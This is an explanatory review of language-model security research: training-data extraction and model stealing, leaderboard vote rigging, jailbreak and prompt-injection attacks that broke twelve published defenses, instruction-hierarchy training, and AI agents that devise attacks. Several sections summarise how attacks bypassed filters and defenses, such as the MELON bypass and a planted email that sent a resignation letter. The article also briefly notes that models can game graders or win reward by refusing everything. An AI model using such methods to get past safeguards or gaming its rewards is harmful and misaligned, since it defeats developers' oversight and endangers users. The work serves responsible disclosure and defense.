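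Breitenbach and Wood (2024), who work on security at the software company Dropbox, report in *Bye Bye Bye* that OpenAI added a filter against repeated words around the time the attack was published. They found that a variation on the attack got past the filter and drew memorized text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told OpenAI on January 24, 2024, and it had blocked the variation by January 29. These filters stopped particular prompts but did not remove the memorized text from the models.

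The model-stealing team involved OpenAI much earlier. They got its permission before extracting anything and attacked only the five production models it had approved. OpenAI confirmed the widths they found and asked them not to publish the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they withheld it. They published the widths of ada and babbage because OpenAI had already retired those models. They then deleted all data from the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Eric Wallace, a co-author, worked at OpenAI by then; he had been at Berkeley when he helped write the ChatGPT paper.

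The closest cooperation was with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the four and several colleagues showed how an attacker could rig the ranking by recognizing a model's answers and always voting for or against it. For most models, a simple classifier could recognize answers to a well-chosen prompt with over 95% accuracy, using only how often each word appeared.

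The team tested the attack only in a simulation, using records of 1.7 million real votes. Moving a leading model by one place often took fewer than 1,000 votes, while moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The attack would have cost about $440 if the site had no defenses. The site already had some protection against bots, and its operators knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

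The researchers told the site in August 2024 and worked on defenses with its developers, who began adding logins and tests to keep out bots. They also attacked a defense of their own, which flags users whose votes look unusual. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target was absent, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking. The team's answer was to publish a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. But an alteration large enough to catch attackers also makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

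### The case for and against publishing

People who object to publishing these attacks are hard to find. The reactions in *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications* (Iyer, 2023) are about AI companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that generative AI is incompetent at protecting privacy, and Justin Sherman, who runs a research and advisory firm, criticized the idea that companies may freely train on anything public on the web.

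There is still a reasonable case against publishing. Engadget's test suggests that the ChatGPT attack partly worked when the paper came out, and the people whose details the model had memorized could do nothing about it. In addition, seven of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI. The results on Gemini make the work look less one-sided, but they appeared only in the revised version.

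The main argument for publishing is that other people find the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that the flaw they found exists whether or not they report it, and that malicious actors would probably discover it too. They note that Finlayson and others found it independently at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues were separately studying how to rig votes on chatbot rankings while the Chatbot Arena work was under way.

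This argument is weaker for the ChatGPT flaw. Dropbox had noticed in April 2023 that repeated text made ChatGPT ignore its instructions, and several people posted about the underlying trick that August. But the Dropbox team thought the strange answers were hallucinations, and Nasr and colleagues note that the people who posted also failed to recognize the output as training data. The paper therefore gave potential attackers new information, but it also gave Dropbox's engineers what they needed to find the gap in OpenAI's filter. A longer delay would probably have achieved little, since OpenAI could add a filter within 90 days but could hardly remove the memorized text without retraining the model.

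Some of the researchers who found the flaw were later among more than 30 signatories of a plan for a better reporting system, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. The plan's lead author, Shayne Longpre, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West." Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarizes the proposal. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow rules of good faith, and companies would protect those who do so and offer rewards for finding flaws. A new center would pass each report to everyone it affects, since a flaw in one company's model may exist in others.

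MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a working demonstration of such a system, FLARE-AI. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. The ChatGPT and model-stealing teams had an easier time reporting their attacks, perhaps because OpenAI was willing to work with them.

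### Extraction from later models

Researchers could still extract training data from production models after 2023. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four models sold commercially in 2025. A. Feder Cooper had also worked on the ChatGPT and model-stealing papers. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book appeared in long, nearly exact passages.

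The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Gemini and Grok complied without a jailbreak, while Claude and GPT-4.1 needed one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so they recovered only 4% of the book from it. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. *Harry Potter* was also an extreme case, as most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

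These results matter more for copyright than for privacy. The researchers chose famous books and already had the opening lines, while the attack on ChatGPT had revealed strangers' contact details without the attackers knowing what to look for. As in 2023, though, a model could refuse a direct request for text it still had memorized. Ahmed and colleagues also gave the companies 90 days' notice, and the method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended in December 2025.

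Newer work on personal data covers only open models. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages containing email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles, and translated the text leading up to each of these details into four other languages. The models could still complete some of the details, and models with better multilingual abilities leaked a larger share. If production models behave the same way, a company that tests for leaks only in English will underestimate them.

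## Breaking defenses of language models, then training a stronger one

The attack on ChatGPT showed that alignment training had hidden memorized text without removing it. In June 2023, five months before publishing that result, the four researchers and seven colleagues had asked more broadly whether alignment training still works when someone deliberately searches for an input that defeats it.

### Text attacks failed and image attacks worked

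An adversarial example is an input an attacker has optimized to make a model fail, such as a photo of a cat with slightly altered pixels that a classifier labels as a truck. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) looked for adversarial examples that would make open chatbots use toxic language. They let the attacker add up to 30 tokens to a conversation and tried two existing algorithms for choosing them.

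In the easier of two setups, the stronger algorithm succeeded 61% of the time against a version of the LLaMA model trained only to chat, but 8% of the time against Vicuna, a version also trained to avoid harmful output. This suggested that alignment training worked, but the algorithm may have been too weak to find attacks that existed.

To check, the researchers gave the algorithms problems they knew had a solution. A language model almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", for example, but with the right text in front it will write something else. For each prompt, the researchers tried up to a million short openings until they found one that led GPT-2 to an unusual next token, then asked the algorithms to find any opening with the same effect. The stronger algorithm solved 11% of these problems, and only 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure against Vicuna was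 poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

Images were much easier to attack than text. The researchers succeeded every time against three open models that accept both. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient toward a harmful answer, but can only swap a word for another word. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better algorithm would achieve the same with text alone. The next month, a team that included Carlini and Nasr published one called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It worked on models without added defenses, but it was slow. A standard run takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimize 20 tokens.

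### The argument against fixed tests

By 2025 researchers had proposed many defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, a malicious email might tell an AI assistant to forward the user's files to a stranger. Most developers tested their defenses on a published list of old attacks, or with a general attack algorithm such as GCG, run with little compute.

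In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues argue that both kinds of test are misleading. Part of their argument is that researchers kept testing language models as if they were image classifiers. Running a standard algorithm is a reasonable way to test an image classifier's defenses, because such algorithms take little compute and break those defenses better than any person can. In ordinary computer security, the best attacks come from people who study a particular system and write something to defeat it. Language models have turned out to be more like ordinary computer systems in this respect, because people still find jailbreaks by trial and error that the algorithms miss.

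Many developers build a defense around examples of known attacks and hope that it will generalize. Partial generalization is still useful in most of machine learning, but an attacker will look for exactly the cases that the defense doesn't cover. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defense robust, so the most a developer can do is try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

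### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The researchers tested this argument on 12 published defenses. The table gives success rates for the automated attacks. The underlying model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for MELON.

| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt, such as a reminder of the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
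| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters out suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94%, but 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% and 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign's developers, for instance, had measured 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks that Tramèr helped create. AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, and developers had quickly learned to defend against them.

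All the attacks repeat the same cycle: propose an input, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them. The gradient attack was a version of GCG, which the team used against only one defense because such methods are still unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes an input, sees how the defended system responds and tries again, for five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacking model's weights to favor whatever scored well. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, as in an evolutionary algorithm, without any change to its weights. For the human attacks, the team ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

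The defense MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarize the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how the defense works. Once the researchers provided one, the attack found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

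Automated attacks can also give misleading results. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo the phrase but had little to do with the defense. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

According to the paper's list of contributions, Nasr and Carlini proposed using reinforcement learning to break these defenses, and three of their coauthors independently had a similar idea. Nasr developed the reinforcement-learning attack, ran those experiments and organized the project. Carlini was responsible for the gradient attack and Chawin Sitawarin for the search attack. Tramèr, Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie proposed the human attacks, which Schulhoff and Ilie then organized.

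### Limits of the results

The success rates can't be used to rank the defenses, since the researchers tested them on different tasks and with different attacks. The rates also depend on the model being defended. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded only 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken these combinations too, but they did not try it. GPT-5 Mini still illustrates their main point, because without any added defense it resisted every fixed attack they tried from AgentDojo, yet the search attack succeeded against it 75% of the time.

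People succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. But the researchers counted a scenario as broken by people if any participant succeeded, and up to 500 people tried each one. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

Because the paper assumes an attacker with ample resources, it also says little about defenses that only make attacks harder. In one scenario from the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON, and 0.4% with it. A company that can block a user after a few suspicious attempts might find that reduction valuable, although MELON gave no such benefit with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting. The authors acknowledge that filters stop unsophisticated attacks and can be a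 useful part of a larger defense, but filters can also make a model less useful. Gemini completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a filter and only 39% with PIGuard.

Public replies from the defenses' developers are hard to find, but some of them were on the team. Sitawarin had helped create StruQ, and Schulhoff had written the guide to Prompt Sandwiching that the paper cites. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, independently supports the findings. In that work, AI coding assistants read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense and devised attacks that raised success rates by up to 50% to 60%. USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper by Nasr and colleagues.

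### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The paper left out one promising type of defense. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr but not Nasr, presents a system called CaMeL that plans its actions before it reads any untrusted content. If a user asks an assistant to summarize a document and email the summary to a colleague, the plan contains only those steps, so a hidden instruction in the document can't add a bank transfer.

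Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL and two similar systems because the team's attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. They add that such systems suit only some tasks. An assistant told to "do whatever is on the to-do list in my inbox" can't make a complete plan without reading the list, and an attacker may have added to it. Fixing the plan in advance therefore makes the assistant less useful, but the protection doesn't depend on recognizing the attack.

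### Training a model to rank its instructions

Before joining OpenAI, Nasr coauthored a May 2025 paper on defending Google's Gemini against prompt injection. At OpenAI he was the seventh of 13 authors on *IH-Challenge*, which presented a new defense. Its first author, Chuan Guo, had helped develop Meta SecAlign, one of the 12 defenses broken in the paper on which Nasr was lead author.

"IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instructions by source. OpenAI's models should give priority to the system message, then to the developer of the application, then to the user, and last to tools, whose output includes web pages and other outside content. In Guo and colleagues' definition, B is the set of responses that the higher-ranked sources allow, and C is the set that satisfies the next source's instructions. The model should choose from B ∩ C, the responses in both sets. If there are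 none, it should ignore the lower-ranked source and choose from B. For example, if the developer asks for answers in English and the user asks for a short answer, the model can satisfy both. If the user asks for French, the model should still answer in English.

Training a model to do this is hard for three reasons. A model may fail because the task is too difficult, which teaches it nothing about ranking. If another language model does the grading, the model in training may learn to fool it. The model may also learn that it can reliably earn rewards by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore used simple tasks that a short computer program can grade, such as never revealing a PIN. They also added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals of these as failures.

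A second language model, without safety training, generates the attacks. It writes a message meant to make the first model break the higher-ranked instruction, tests it, gets the grade and revises it. The attacker does not learn, but it always works against the latest version of the defender, so its attacks have to get harder as the defender improves. This addresses a weakness Nasr and colleagues had identified in defenses like Meta SecAlign, which were trained on attacks prepared in advance. Research on image classifiers had already shown that training gives meaningful robustness only if the attacks are optimized during training.

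The researchers applied this method to GPT-5 Mini and paid 127 people to attack the original and the new model, with a bounty for success. The testers could revise their attacks without limit. The original model withstood 63.8% of these efforts and the new one 88.2%, even though testers made more attempts per task against the new one. The new model's scores on science and mathematics questions did not fall. Its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The paper calls these slight regressions, while the company's announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions".

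By the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, this is a much better evaluation than most of the 12 defenses originally received. Guo and colleagues used attackers who could adapt, and also trained an attacking model against the finished defender with the method Nasr used in 2025. That attacker's success rate kept climbing during training, though it stayed lower when a second model checked the defender's answers. The new model is therefore harder to beat, but it would not count as robust under the 2025 paper's strict definition.

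There are two further reasons for caution about the 88.2%. First, it appears to count each tester's effort separately, whereas the 2025 paper counted a scenario as broken if anyone succeeded. With more than a dozen testers on most tasks, the share of tasks that somebody managed to break could be much higher than 12%. Second, the testers attacked the types of task the model had trained on. For prompt injection, the paper relies mainly on fixed tests, including an internal OpenAI benchmark on which the score rose from 44% to 100%. Nasr and his coauthors had warned against this kind of evidence five months earlier.

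*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tests a different limitation. Because an AI agent may receive instructions from many people, files and other agents, the benchmark gives models conflicting instructions with up to 12 ranks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the 853 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. To pass, a model had to follow every winning instruction and, on coding tasks, also write working code. None of the instructions were disguised attacks, so the benchmark doesn't measure resistance to an adversary, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the model from *IH-Challenge*. But the results suggest that a model can learn to rank four familiar sources without learning to follow rankings in general.

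### OpenAI's expectations

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. The company had used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, then used the attacks that model found to train the browser's agent. One attack was an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Neither this post nor the next one names Nasr as an author.

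In March 2026, Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu described a complementary approach in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*. They wrote that filters usually miss well-developed attacks because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. They compared an AI agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds they can give, because some callers will inevitably deceive them. Similarly, ChatGPT asks for confirmation or blocks the action when it detects that an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. Like CaMeL, this approach aims to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

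Training seems to have made attacks harder. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it leak a secret, and nobody succeeded. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might succeed.

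### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason developers skip them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), including Nasr and Tramèr, tested whether AI agents could do the work. They collected 51 implementations of defenses against adversarial images from researchers' own code, and 24 more from a course that presents such defenses as clean exercises. An agent succeeded if its altered images cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half.

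Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only about 13% of the real defenses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defenses (21%). Much of its trouble was with the code. It got 31 of the 51 real defenses into a usable form and worked out gradients for 22, but successfully attacked only 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow programming library. Carlini and colleagues concluded that tests based on tidy exercises can greatly overstate what an agent could do to a real system.

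The agents improved quickly. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published at the machine-learning conference ICML later in 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and a combination of agents broke 37%. By 2026 an agent could also invent new methods. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an agent improve existing attack algorithms for language models. On dangerous requests to an open safety model, the agent's algorithms succeeded up to 40% of the time, compared with at most 10% for existing ones.
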